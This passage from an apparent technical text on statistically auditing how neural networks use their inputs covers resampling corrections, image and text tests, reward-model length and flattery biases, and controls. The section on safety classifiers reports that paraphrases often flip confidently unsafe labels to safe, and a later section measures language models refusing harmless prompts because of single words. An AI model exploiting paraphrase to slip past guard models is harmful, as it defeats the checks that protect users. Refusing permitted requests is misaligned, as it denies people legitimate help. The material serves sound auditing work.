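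If every pair of importances has a correlation of r and each has variance v, the average has variance v[r + (1 − r)/J], but S² estimates only v(1 − r). The correct variance is therefore S² multiplied by

1/J + r/(1 − r)

The data do not reveal r directly. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 that amounts to setting r equal to the share of cases in the test part, which turns the factor into

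1/J + n_test/n_train

With 15 subsamples and half as many test cases as training cases, the factor is 1/15 + 1/2, or 0.567, instead of 0.067, which makes the interval √8.5, or 2.9, times as wide. If the 15 importances average 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, the uncorrected interval runs from 2.3 to 3.7 and the corrected one from 1.1 to 4.9. The correction keeps the standard error above S × √(n_test/n_train), here 0.85 points, however many times an analyst retrains on the same data. Without it, more retraining could make the interval arbitrarily narrow.

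An average over trainings can hide differences between networks. An average importance of 3 could mean that every network has an importance near 3, or that half have 6 and half have 0. The J separate values are a better guide to whether training usually produces a network that relies on the input.

### Measured coverage

Molnar and colleagues measured how often 95% intervals contained the true learner importance. They simulated two outcomes, one linear in the inputs and one not, and fitted linear models, decision trees and random forests 15 times to each data set. They repeated this 10,000 times. The coverage with 1,000 cases was:

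| Model | True relationship | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear | 25% | 68% | 21% | 60% |
| Linear model | Nonlinear | 25% | 67% | 21% | 59% |
| Random forest | Linear | 42% | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Random forest | Nonlinear | 41% | 89% | 38% | 86% |
| Decision tree | Linear | 42% | 90% | 34% | 81% |
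| Decision tree | Nonlinear | 58% | 97% | 46% | 92% |

When each model had fresh data, the uncorrected intervals had the intended coverage of 95%, so the shared cases caused the shortfall. The correction helps a great deal but assumes that the correlation r depends only on how many cases the repetitions share. For the linear models, an r of about 0.74 would explain both bootstrap figures, but the correction assumed about 0.37. Coverage got worse as the number of repetitions grew from 2 to 30, and Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15.

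None of these models was a neural network. Networks also vary with their random starting weights, which might make the importances less alike and the correction more adequate, but this needs testing.

Confidence intervals that ignore variation from the choice of evaluation cases can be as misleading as those that ignore variation from training. Molnar and colleagues also studied partial dependence, the average output when every case is given the same value of one input. For a correctly specified linear model and 200 cases, intervals based only on uncertainty in the model's coefficients had 34% coverage. Intervals from corrected subsampling were almost three times as wide and had 95% coverage.

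Burk and colleagues include the correction for permutation importance in their package xplainfi (March 2026). In their demonstration, the corrected intervals were the widest and the uncorrected ones the narrowest. Intervals spanning the middle 95% of the separate importances fell in between. The demonstration did not measure coverage, and Burk and colleagues think there are too few coverage studies to justify adding more kinds of interval to the package. They also cite newer advice to use 25 subsamples with 90% of the cases for training. With these settings, the corrected interval is only 1.9 times as wide as the uncorrected one, but each importance comes from fewer test cases.

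Even a corrected interval for learner importance does not show whether an input helps to determine the outcome. In the same demonstration, the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. For boosted decision trees trained on subsamples of 5,000 cases, shuffling x₂ lowered the explained share of variance by 0.0011, with a corrected interval from 0.0005 to 0.0017 (p = 0.004). The trees evidently use x₂ a little, but the p-value is not evidence that x₂ helps to determine the outcome.

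### Missing values

Hospital records often have gaps, and the values used to fill them are another source of variation. *Single imputation* fills each gap once, for example with the input's average, and then treats the guess as a measured value. *Multiple imputation* creates several completed data sets with different plausible values, calculates the importance in each, and adds the variation between data sets to the variation within them.

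*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (December 2025) compared single and multiple imputation on simulated data sets of 1,000 cases with 10%, 20% or 40% of the values missing. It used linear models and boosted trees, 1,000 repetitions and the Nadeau–Bengio correction. Single imputation gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, and in most settings only multiple imputation came close to 95% coverage. When missing values were replaced with averages, the intervals for the boosted trees' permutation importance became narrower as more data went missing.

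The same study deleted 40% of the values in a data set of 1,599 red wines. Filling the gaps with averages raised the error in predicting quality from 0.41 to 0.48 but greatly reduced the estimated importance of alcohol, the strongest predictor.

If the hospital's software fills in missing values before the network runs, an auditor of the deployed network should fill them in by the same rule. For example, when the software replaces a missing oxygen reading with the average, the average is the input the network receives for that patient. Importance measured with the same rule therefore describes the system as it is used on patients. Multiple imputation instead estimates what the importance would have been with complete records.

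### Where the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap sample of n draws from n cases includes only about 63% of the original cases, some of them several times. If the developer's code then divides the sample into five parts and tunes the network on each part in turn, training on the other four, about 55% of the records in the tuning part also appear in the training data. A network that memorises records will look better than it is, so tuning will favour networks that overfit. Molnar and colleagues warn of this leak. Assigning the original cases to the training and tuning parts before duplicating any of them prevents it.

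Confidence intervals also miss errors that all the networks share, because resampling shows only how much the networks differ. Suppose the outcome is x plus noise, x has variance 1, and a weight penalty leads every training run to a network close to 0.8x. Shuffling x then raises the squared error by about 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, compared with 2 for the true relationship. With more data, the interval narrows around 1.6, which is correct for the training procedure but not for the relationship between x and the outcome. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that intervals for the true relationship require an unbiased training procedure, an assumption nobody can test.

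A confidence interval can miss the true value more often as the sample grows, if its width shrinks faster than the estimate's bias. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, posted in November 2026, studies networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. One simulation estimated the total squared height of a curve, with intervals from a large-sample formula. With a penalty of 0.01, coverage fell from 58% with 100 cases to 0.3% with 3,000, because the bias shrank only from 0.16 to 0.07 while the interval's half-width shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. With a penalty of one millionth, coverage rose from 89% to 95%.

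The same study tested bootstrap intervals for the network's output at 31 points. One version, the residual bootstrap, creates new outcomes much as Racine's test does, by adding randomly drawn prediction errors to fitted values. When the true curve was a straight line with a sharp peak in the middle, observed coverage near the peak sometimes fell below 50% for networks with ReLU units. Networks with smooth S-shaped units did better, and both kinds did well on a gentler curve. The low coverage probably arises because a network that flattens the peak also generates its bootstrap outcomes from the flattened curve, so the retrained networks give similar, wrong heights. The penalty was one millionth, so a small penalty does not guarantee good coverage everywhere.

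Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, address this by widening the interval. They average the outputs of many bootstrap networks and add a margin that depends on how badly such networks predict held-out cases. They prove that, if the outcomes are bounded, the interval contains the true average outcome at least 95% of the time, and they report that it reached the intended coverage in their experiments. But the guarantee is an average over new cases, so it could hold even if the interval missed for every patient near a sharp peak, provided such patients are rare. Both studies concern the network's output, so their coverage figures may not apply to importances.

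### The bootstrap when the true effect is zero

For measures of input use that cannot be negative, the bootstrap fails when the true value is zero, the value that matters most because it means the input is unused. The least-squares fit to 1,000 complete cases, where the true weight of X₂ is zero, is again an example. The squared slope is T = ŵ², where ŵ is the fitted weight, and each bootstrap sample gives a new squared slope T′. The bootstrap weights cluster around ŵ instead of zero, so the spread of T′ around T differs from the spread of T around its true value of zero, even with more data. White and Racine's correction removes this distortion when the bootstrap is used for a test.

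For a useless input, an uncorrected interval has 0% coverage of the true value, zero, however many cases or bootstrap samples the analyst uses. Every T′ is positive, so after cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5%, the analyst is left with an interval entirely above zero. Anyone who took such an interval as evidence of an effect would find an effect for every useless input. The bootstrap values are also too high on average, about 0.01 compared with 0.005 for T itself. An interval for the signed weight avoids the problem because ŵ can be positive or negative, but a curved response has no single weight to use.

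Another approach is to create data in which the effect is zero. Ewald and colleagues describe a method called PIMP that shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, and measures each input's permutation importance again. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the original importance with the results. Shuffling the outcomes preserves the correlations among the inputs, but it makes every input useless at once. An input that is useless alongside several useful ones may behave differently.

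The problem does not arise for a fixed network, because the auditor knows its function exactly and resamples only the evaluation cases. If a deterministic network ignores an input, changing that input leaves the output unchanged in every bootstrap sample.

The ranking of inputs by importance can be uncertain even for a fixed network. Neuhof and Benjamini give an example with a model of bicycle rentals, in which the order of the inputs depended on which 50 cases they used. One order appeared in 69% of samples and another in 29%. Bootstrapping the ranks directly gave intervals that missed the true ranks. Their method compares every pair of inputs with a paired test, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many inputs are significantly more or less important than each one. If one of eight inputs is significantly more important than three others and significantly less important than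 one, its rank is between 2 and 5. If the paired tests are valid, all eight intervals contain the true ranks simultaneously at least 95% of the time.

### Averaging networks before measuring importance

Learner importance averages the importances of separate networks. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the networks' outputs first and measuring the importance of the combined model. The order matters because error is not a linear function of the output. If the outcome is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 12, their squared errors average 4, but their average prediction is 10, which has an error of zero.

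The advantage is largest for removal and retraining. The estimated importance is the error without the input minus the error with it, and each of these errors includes the imperfections of its own network. Averaging the importances leaves these imperfections in place, while averaging the networks first reduces them. For squared error and B networks whose outputs have a correlation of ρ, Paillard and colleagues derive that the error in the importance shrinks, apart from sampling error, by a factor of

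ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

Averaging ten networks whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance to 0.55 of a single network's, a drop of almost half. Averaging cannot remove bias, so this calculation assumes that bias affects the networks with and without the input equally.

Paillard and colleagues simulated three benchmark problems with 512 cases and 20 inputs, and trained networks with three hidden layers on bootstrap samples. Over 100 repetitions of each problem, the combined model consistently estimated removal importance more accurately and better separated relevant from irrelevant inputs.

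They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people, using ten sets of boosted trees. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the separate models. The importance of two proteins that earlier research links to insulin and body fat was also clearer in the combined model.

For permutation importance, averaging the networks first gives nearly the same result as averaging their importances. The same network produces both the original and the shuffled predictions, so most of its imperfections cancel in the subtraction. In the example with a weight penalty, a network bx has an importance of 2b, so the average of several importances equals the importance of the average network.

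The combined model can behave very differently from each network in it. Suppose one training run produces the faulty triage network, which favours patients at one admission desk, and another produces a network that favours the other desk by the same amount. The average of their scores doesn't depend on the desk, which is correct because the desk has no bearing on illness. But if the hospital runs only one of the networks, patients' scores will depend on the desk. If the hospital runs both and averages their scores, the auditor should test the average, since that is the deployed model.

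## Text, images and models with random outputs

So far each input has had its own column, such as age or scanner type, which an auditor can shuffle or change. Images and text have no such columns, and testing every pixel or word position as a separate input would give results that mean little.

### Regions of an image

Suppose the hospital replaces the triage network's chest measurements with the X-ray, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the portable machine prints a small "P" in one corner. The network may rely heavily on that letter, but shuffling any one of the 50,176 pixels would hardly change its scores because the rest of the letter would stay legible. The three redundant scanner entries caused the same problem on a much smaller scale. A pixel's position also has no fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung tissue in the next.

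Dai and colleagues therefore test whole regions. For their one-split test, they fill the region with a constant value before training the second network. They also tried it on film reviews, with groups of words instead of regions:

| Data | Part removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 14,251 handwritten sevens and nines | Two areas near the bottom | 0.17 and 0.33 |
| | Area of the nine's loop | < 0.001 |
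| 5,863 chest X-rays, with or without pneumonia | Left lung | 0.026 |
| | Right lung | 0.021 |
| | Strip between the lungs | 0.995 |
| 11,709 faces with seven expressions | Mouth | 0.001 |
| | Nose | 0.69 |
| 50,000 film reviews, positive or negative | 350 common positive words | 0.029 |
| | 350 common negative words | 0.001 |
| | 350 neutral words | 0.34 |

These results match what most people would expect, but some of the evidence is thin. The less powerful two-split test found no effect of either lung or of any group of words. The comparison of words is also uneven. The positive and negative words were the most frequent of their kind, while the neutral words were selected at random and so were likely rarer, and removing rarer words changes fewer reviews.

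A fixed rectangle works for faces because software had already aligned them, putting the mouth in nearly the same place in every image. Everyday objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, so Dai and colleagues chose a separate region in each image with Grad-CAM, which marks the pixels with the most influence on a network's classification. They detected no effect from removing the top 5% of pixels (p = 0.31), but did detect one from removing the top 10% (p = 0.006).

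All of these tests retrain the network, so they measure what the images contain. An auditor of a fixed network would cover the region and run the same network again. This brings back the problem of extrapolation, because the network may never have seen an X-ray with a grey rectangle in it. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by training the second network on covered images. The auditor can reduce it by swapping in the same corner from another patient's X-ray, which looks more realistic, though the edges may not match. If grey, blurred and swapped corners all change the scores by about the same amount, the loss of the corner's original content is a more likely cause than the replacement used.

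### Words, attributes and stated facts

The same position in two letters can hold unrelated words, so the smallest useful unit to test in text is a word or phrase wherever it occurs. Auditors also test attributes of a whole text, such as its length or politeness, and facts that the text states about a person, such as a loan applicant's religion. A stated fact is the most similar to a column in a table. If every application follows the same template, the auditor can swap the fact between applicants without changing the rest. Politeness is spread over the whole text, so the auditor has to rewrite the text to change it.

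Language models can now rewrite text easily, but they may change more than the auditor asked for. These extra changes matter a great deal in tests of reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, training will produce a language model whose answers are too long.

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers does not show whether length itself raises the score, because the long answers may also be better. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) therefore had a language model change one attribute of each text and compared the scores. To see how this can go wrong, they tested whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on its score, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. The rewriting model changed the opening as instructed but also corrected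 the typos.

In one example, the original review scored −7.6. The rewritten version, which no longer started with a vowel, scored −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and also scored −5.6. The two ways of estimating the effect of the vowel give:

One rewrite: original − first rewrite = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Two rewrites: second rewrite − first rewrite = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

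The estimate from one rewrite includes the effect of the typos. The estimate from two rewrites compares texts that have both been through the rewriting model, so the changes the model tends to make to both cancel out. Over the whole data set, the one-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

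Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. The first condition fails in some of their own examples. To make one answer more negative, the rewriting model changed "able" to "unable" in a statement about what a degree in criminal justice can provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The negative version is also false, so the drop may have little to do with tone. Rewriting twice cannot separate the effects of truth and tone, because they changed together in both directions.

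### Reward models and the length of answers

Using two rewrites, Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on several leading reward models than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was designed to correct another's biases, including length, and its improvement over that model also looked smaller with two rewrites.

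*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same rewriting method but also asked people which version they preferred. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. Four reward models and three commercial language models judged the pairs, and the human verdict was the majority choice of three people. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of comparisons and the one formatted as a list in 89.5%.

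The figure for length is weak evidence of a preference. With 100 pairs, a model that chose at random would favour one version or the other at least 60 times in about 6% of experiments. Averaging over several models adds less information than it seems to, because the models all judged answers to the same queries. The rewrites also added content. In the published example, a short answer about the benefits of exercise became a long one that recommended jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might reasonably prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information.

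The human verdicts help to show which of the reward models' dependences are faults. Their strong preference for lists was mostly harmless by this standard, because they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. After retraining to penalise all five attributes, disagreement over vagueness and jargon fell sharply, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the retraining had partly removed a preference that people share.

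Human judgments are unnecessary when the right answer is known. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, whose correct answers can be short or very long. A reward model that scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one has made a mistake.

### Safety classifiers and surface wording

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It should respond to what a text means, but it may have learned to respond to particular words. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a quick first screen for text classifiers. If a word usually goes with the label "unsafe", the auditor collects safe texts that contain it and checks whether the classifier labels them unsafe more often than texts without the word. This compares groups of different texts, so a positive result only justifies a follow-up test with edited pairs.

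*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar comparison for harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One classifier, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, or about 2 and 12 prompts out of 113. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. But the prompts with three such words may also differ from the others in other ways.

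In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase answers and ran six classifiers on the originals and the paraphrases. Depending on the classifier, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. The reverse happened for fewer than 1% of the answers confidently labelled safe.

These classifiers are deterministic, so a single changed label proves that the wording matters, as long as the meaning stayed the same. That condition is the weak point, because the same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning. The percentages also depend on the number of paraphrases. If each one independently has a 5% chance of changing the label, ten of them will change it at least once in about 40% of cases. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers were in the confidently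 unsafe group.

A classifier that labels everything safe would pass any test of this kind. When Pinneri and Louizos trained classifiers to give every paraphrase the average score of its group, the labels changed less often, but accuracy fell because the scores drifted towards "safe". An auditor therefore also needs pairs in which the label *should* change. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data in which each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that has a legitimate purpose but shares its topic and much of its sensitive vocabulary. A classifier that relies on keywords will give both prompts the same label.

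### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt 30% of the time, two runs on that prompt will produce one safe and one unsafe answer with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. So if the answer changes once after the prompt is edited, the change may be due to chance, which can't happen with a deterministic network.

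The null hypothesis is now that the edit leaves the *distribution* of answers unchanged. To test this for a single prompt, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) draws several answers to the original prompt and several to the edited one, measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and shuffles the labels "original" and "edited" among them. With five answers to each version, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping every label doesn't change the distance between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. If the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the answers may still differ in ways the similarity measure misses.

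An auditor can also avoid random sampling by having the model always choose its most probable next word. *SafeStart* (2026) does this to compare versions of a model on 472 harmful requests. But if users receive randomly sampled answers, the auditor has tested a different system from the one they use. Rounding differences between runs can also change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the answers may diverge from there.

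### Swapping labels within pairs

Most audits cover many prompts. Suppose an auditor edits 200 prompts in the same way and draws one answer to each original and each edited prompt. The answer changes from safe to unsafe in 30 pairs and from unsafe to safe in 12. The label stays the same in the other 158.

If the edit does nothing, the labels "original" and "edited" are mere tags within each pair, and the auditor can swap them. Swapping has no effect on the 158 unchanged pairs. Each of the 42 changed pairs is equally likely to go either way: if the chance of an unsafe answer is q for both versions, then a change in either direction has probability q(1 − q). The number of changes towards "unsafe" therefore behaves like the number of heads in 42 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

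p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 42 tosses) = 0.008

This is the sign test, called the exact McNemar test when the outcomes are binary. The edit raises the share of unsafe answers by (30 − 12)/200, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15.

Many of the 42 changes may be due to chance, so it would be wrong to attribute all 30 newly unsafe answers to the edit. The auditor can estimate how many changes are due to chance by running the *unedited* prompts twice. If 24 pairs of identical prompts also disagree, answers often change in both directions without an edit, and only the surplus in one direction is evidence about the edit. The test also misses effects that cancel, as when an edit makes some prompts riskier and others safer by the same amount.

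Drawing several answers per prompt reduces the random error. If each of 200 prompts has a 30% chance of an unsafe answer and the edit has no effect, the difference in unsafe-answer rates between the two versions has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points with one answer each and 1.4 points with ten. The effect of the edit can also vary from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts can reduce the error from that variation. A bootstrap should therefore redraw whole prompts with all their answers. Treating 200 prompts with ten answers each as 2,000 independent cases would make the interval too narrow.

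The labels often come from another model, whose mistakes can depend on the edit. If the edit adds an alarming word and the answers repeat it, the judging model may label them unsafe for that reason alone. As a check in *SafeStart*, two people labelled 587 answers without knowing which version had produced each one, and they agreed with each other on 97.3%.

### Demographic details in decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied the paired test to seven language models released in 2025. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. For each case, another model wrote two versions that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's gender, religion or tone. The tested model then made one randomly sampled decision on each version. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of details tested,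 typically 30 to 190 per model. They reported a detail's effect only if the model seldom gave that detail as a reason for its decisions.

They found 52 such effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. One of the largest was in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, where stating a minority ethnicity instead of a majority one raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points across 1,490 applications (p = 3 × 10⁻¹³).

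For a third of the 52 effects, the published 95% interval includes zero even though the paired test rejected the null hypothesis at a much stricter level, probably because the intervals use a formula for two independent groups. Judging from the p-value for the loan decisions, roughly 120 decisions changed one way and 30 the other, which gives a paired interval of about 4.4 to 7.6 points, narrower than the published 2.7 to 9.3. Arcuschin and colleagues also describe their effects as lower bounds, which is doubtful. Their strict thresholds do exclude small effects, but keeping only significant results and stopping early when an effect looks strong tend to exaggerate the effects that remain.

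An audit with 200 pairs would have missed most of these effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the decisions change, a test on 200 pairs at the 5% level has 80% power only for effects of at least 8.9 percentage points. At the 0.1% level, used to allow for many tests, the minimum rises to 13.1 points.

A filter removed 42% of the candidate details because rewriting them also changed something else. It still let through some unlikely combinations, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia, which raise the same concern about extrapolation as shuffled records.

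### Single words and refusals

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied harmless prompts that language models refuse to answer. They replaced one word in each prompt with a synonym not associated with harm, and drew ten answers to each version. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models.

A study like this needs a control, because prompts chosen for having been refused will tend to be refused less often the next time, even with no edit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced a word they expected to be irrelevant. This changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, and every interval included zero. The difference between the two kinds of replacement is good evidence that particular words matter. However, the effect sizes apply only to the most sensitive word in each prompt, which the researchers found using the model's internal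 activity.

They also appended alarming words to 20 harmless prompts that the development model almost never refused. This raised its refusal rate by 37 points more than appending neutral words did. In nearly 99% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the increase is not clear evidence that the model was responding to surface wording. Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test, because adding a word can change what a prompt asks for.

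### Which tests carry over to large models

Tests that only run the fixed network work at any size, while those that retrain it many times soon become impractical:

| Test | Use with a large language model |
|---|---|
| Change an input and compare outputs | Yes, with edited pairs and a paired test if outputs are random |
| Bootstrap over evaluation cases | Yes, redrawing whole prompts |
| Permutation importance | Only where facts have a fixed place in the text, or for whole blocks |
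| Conditional randomization test | Rarely, because it needs an accurate model of the attribute given the rest of the text |
| Removal tests | Only for small networks or a short final stage of training |
| Retraining on hundreds of shuffled or bootstrap data sets | No |
| Wald test and the formula for the mean squared slope | No |

The tests in the last row fail for reasons other than the computation they require. Their theory covers only networks with a single small hidden layer, and in many image and text networks no weight belongs to just one input. An image network typically applies the same weights at every position, so no set of weights belongs to the corner with the letter "P".

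The main obstacle to the other retraining tests is the amount of computation they require. Dai and colleagues' one-split test, combined over five splits, requires about ten training runs, which took less than two minutes in their simulations with 10,000 cases. But training a large language model just once can occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

Reward models and safety classifiers are a partial exception. Developers usually make them by giving an existing language model a short extra round of training, which is practical to repeat. Bharadwaj and colleagues, and Pinneri and Louizos, both used such a round to correct faults they had found. An auditor with the same access could repeat the round from different random starts and count how many of the resulting classifiers respond to a given keyword. The count would show whether the extra training usually produces dependence on the keyword,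 but every classifier would start from the same language model and share any tendencies it already had.

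## Checking the tests on networks whose inputs are known

A bug can make an audit wrong as easily as bad statistics can. If the code shuffles the wrong column, a network that depends on the scanner type will appear not to use it. Before relying on an audit of the triage network, the auditor can run the same code on networks whose use of an input is known and count the false alarms and misses.

### A network that cannot use the input

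For a negative control, the auditor copies the deployed network and sets the first-layer weights for one input, say the scanner entry, to zero. To keep the copy close to the original, the auditor multiplies each old weight by the input's average and adds the result to the constant of the hidden unit that weight fed into.

The scanner entry can no longer affect the output, so the correct results are known. The output change and the permutation importance are zero, the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, and the shuffle test gives p = 1. Any other result means the code is faulty or the auditor has overlooked a route from the entry to the output. Code that mishandles ties gives p = 0.001 instead of 1. Another common fault is leaving dropout on. Dropout is a training technique that switches off hidden units at random, so two runs on the same record differ. There is an overlooked route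 if the hospital's software uses the scanner entry to correct the chest measurements before the network receives them.

An image network has no weights that apply only to one corner, so the auditor can instead paint that corner grey in every image before it enters the network.

A network can respond to a signal that was absent from its training data, so leaving the signal out of training does not guarantee that the network ignores it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) trained one emotion classifier on speech recordings with planted coughs and another on the original recordings, which probably contained very few coughs. For the first classifier, an explanation method located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method also gave a cough some importance in the second classifier. This is not necessarily a false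 alarm, because the second classifier may in fact respond to coughs.

### Noise columns and repeated training

Zeroing weights does not work for checking tests that retrain the network, because retraining would change those weights. For these tests, the auditor adds a column of random numbers to the data, trains a network on all the columns, and runs the whole audit.

Independent noise is an easy check, however, and would not reveal the false positives that correlation caused in Mandel and Barnett's test. A harder control is a noisy copy of a real input z with variance 1:

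copy = 0.9z + 0.44e

where e is fresh random noise, also with variance 1. The copy has a correlation of 0.9 with z but adds nothing to what z already provides. The correct result for each control depends on the question:

| Control | Output change | Permutation importance | Test of information beyond the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | Exactly zero | Exactly zero | No use as a control, since the data are unchanged |
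| Independent noise column | Usually above zero | Significant in at most 5% of runs | Significant in at most 5% of runs |
| Noisy copy of a real input | Usually above zero | Can be significant, and rightly so | Significant in at most 5% of runs |
| Planted input that the network needs | Large | Large | Significant, if nothing else carries the same information |

An output change above zero for a noise column is no false alarm, and its size is a useful yardstick for the real inputs.

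One run is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, so the auditor should repeat the training from different random starts, or seeds. Every run needs a fresh noise column, because a shared column that happens to correlate with the outcomes in the evaluation set would tend to cause the same false alarm in every run. In 20 runs of an exact 5% test, we would expect one false alarm. Three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time, so four false alarms are a good reason to stop and look for a fault.

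### A network that must use the input

*UNMASK* edited 13 patterns of wording out of film reviews and found that none had a significant effect on a sentiment classifier. It treats this as the correct result, but nobody had built the classifier to ignore those patterns, and a test that never flags anything would pass this or any other negative control. More reassuringly, the same procedure flagged nine of ten patterns in a network trained to compare sentences.

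A positive control requires a network that can predict the outcome only by using a known input. To create one, the auditor can shuffle the outcomes across the training records, so that the real inputs carry no information about them, and then add a column equal to the shuffled outcome. A network that does better than chance on new records made the same way must be using the added column. If half the outcomes are urgent, shuffling that column should reduce accuracy from nearly 100% to about 50%.

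Almost any working test will detect that. The auditor can find out what the test would miss by restoring the real outcomes and making the planted column agree with them in, say, 95%, 80% or 60% of records. The network may then use the real inputs instead of the column, so the auditor has to confirm that it uses the column by changing the entry directly. Suppose the test detects the planted column in all 20 runs when it moves scores by five points, but in only nine of 20 when it moves them by one. A negative result for the scanner type is then fair evidence against a five-point effect but almost no evidence against a one-point effect. Even 20 detections out of 20 show only that the power is probably above 86%, since a test with less power would detect the column in all 20 runs less than 5% of the time.

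The planted input should also resemble the suspected one. For example, to find out whether a test misses redundant inputs, such as the three scanner entries, researchers would need to copy the planted input into three columns rather than put it in only one.

### Planted signals and explanation methods

Researchers have used planted signals mostly to evaluate explanation methods, many of which produce a heat map of the pixels that supposedly matter to a network. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of training images. Among the hand X-rays, for instance, only those of children before puberty had the initials.

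The researchers checked each network by adding the signal to images that it had not assigned to the matching class. If more than 85% of these images moved to that class, the network served as a positive control. If fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class, it served as a negative control. The researchers excluded networks that met neither condition, so the study covers only clear cases.

The heat maps highlighted the initials in networks that relied on them, but often in the other networks too. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map showing only the signal, where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with the initials, maps made from the slope at each pixel scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the initials and 0.76 for networks that did not. Some of the highlighting in the second group may reflect real responses to the initials, as with the coughs,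 because the 10% limit shows only that the initials seldom changed the predicted class. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

Two hundred people then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among people who had not been warned about false signals, those who saw explanations gave the defective classifiers a median of 3, and those who saw only predictions gave 4. Among people who had been warned, only the users of TCAV clearly rejected the defective classifiers, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user supplies.

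The check that sorted the networks into controls, adding the initials and running each network again, was a test of input use and needed no heat map. Anyone who suspects that a network uses the initials should do the same. Heat maps would be more useful if they could reveal a signal that nobody suspects, but Adebayo and colleagues found them unreliable for this. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals.

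Later studies vary the strength of the signal, which is a more demanding test than comparing extremes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four rates and checked whether the importance assigned to genuine concepts fell along with accuracy on clean images. Its method passed on both image collections, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, while none of three variants of a rival method passed reliably on both. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted signals in classifiers that read images and text together. Its method flagged every case with a signal in the image and raised no false alarms, but missed about a quarter of the cases with a signal in the text.

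Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which the patient's sex almost always matched the diagnosis. They ranked the image regions by importance and correlated the ranking with that of a network trained to recognise sex, after allowing for a baseline network trained on balanced data. The correlation was about 0.9 when only 50 of the 10,000 images were exceptions, and it fell towards zero as they added more.

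Their p-values are less convincing than this trend because they come from shuffling the regions, which treats regions as exchangeable. Neighbouring regions of a heat map tend to have similar values, and shuffling removes that similarity, so the p-values are probably too small.

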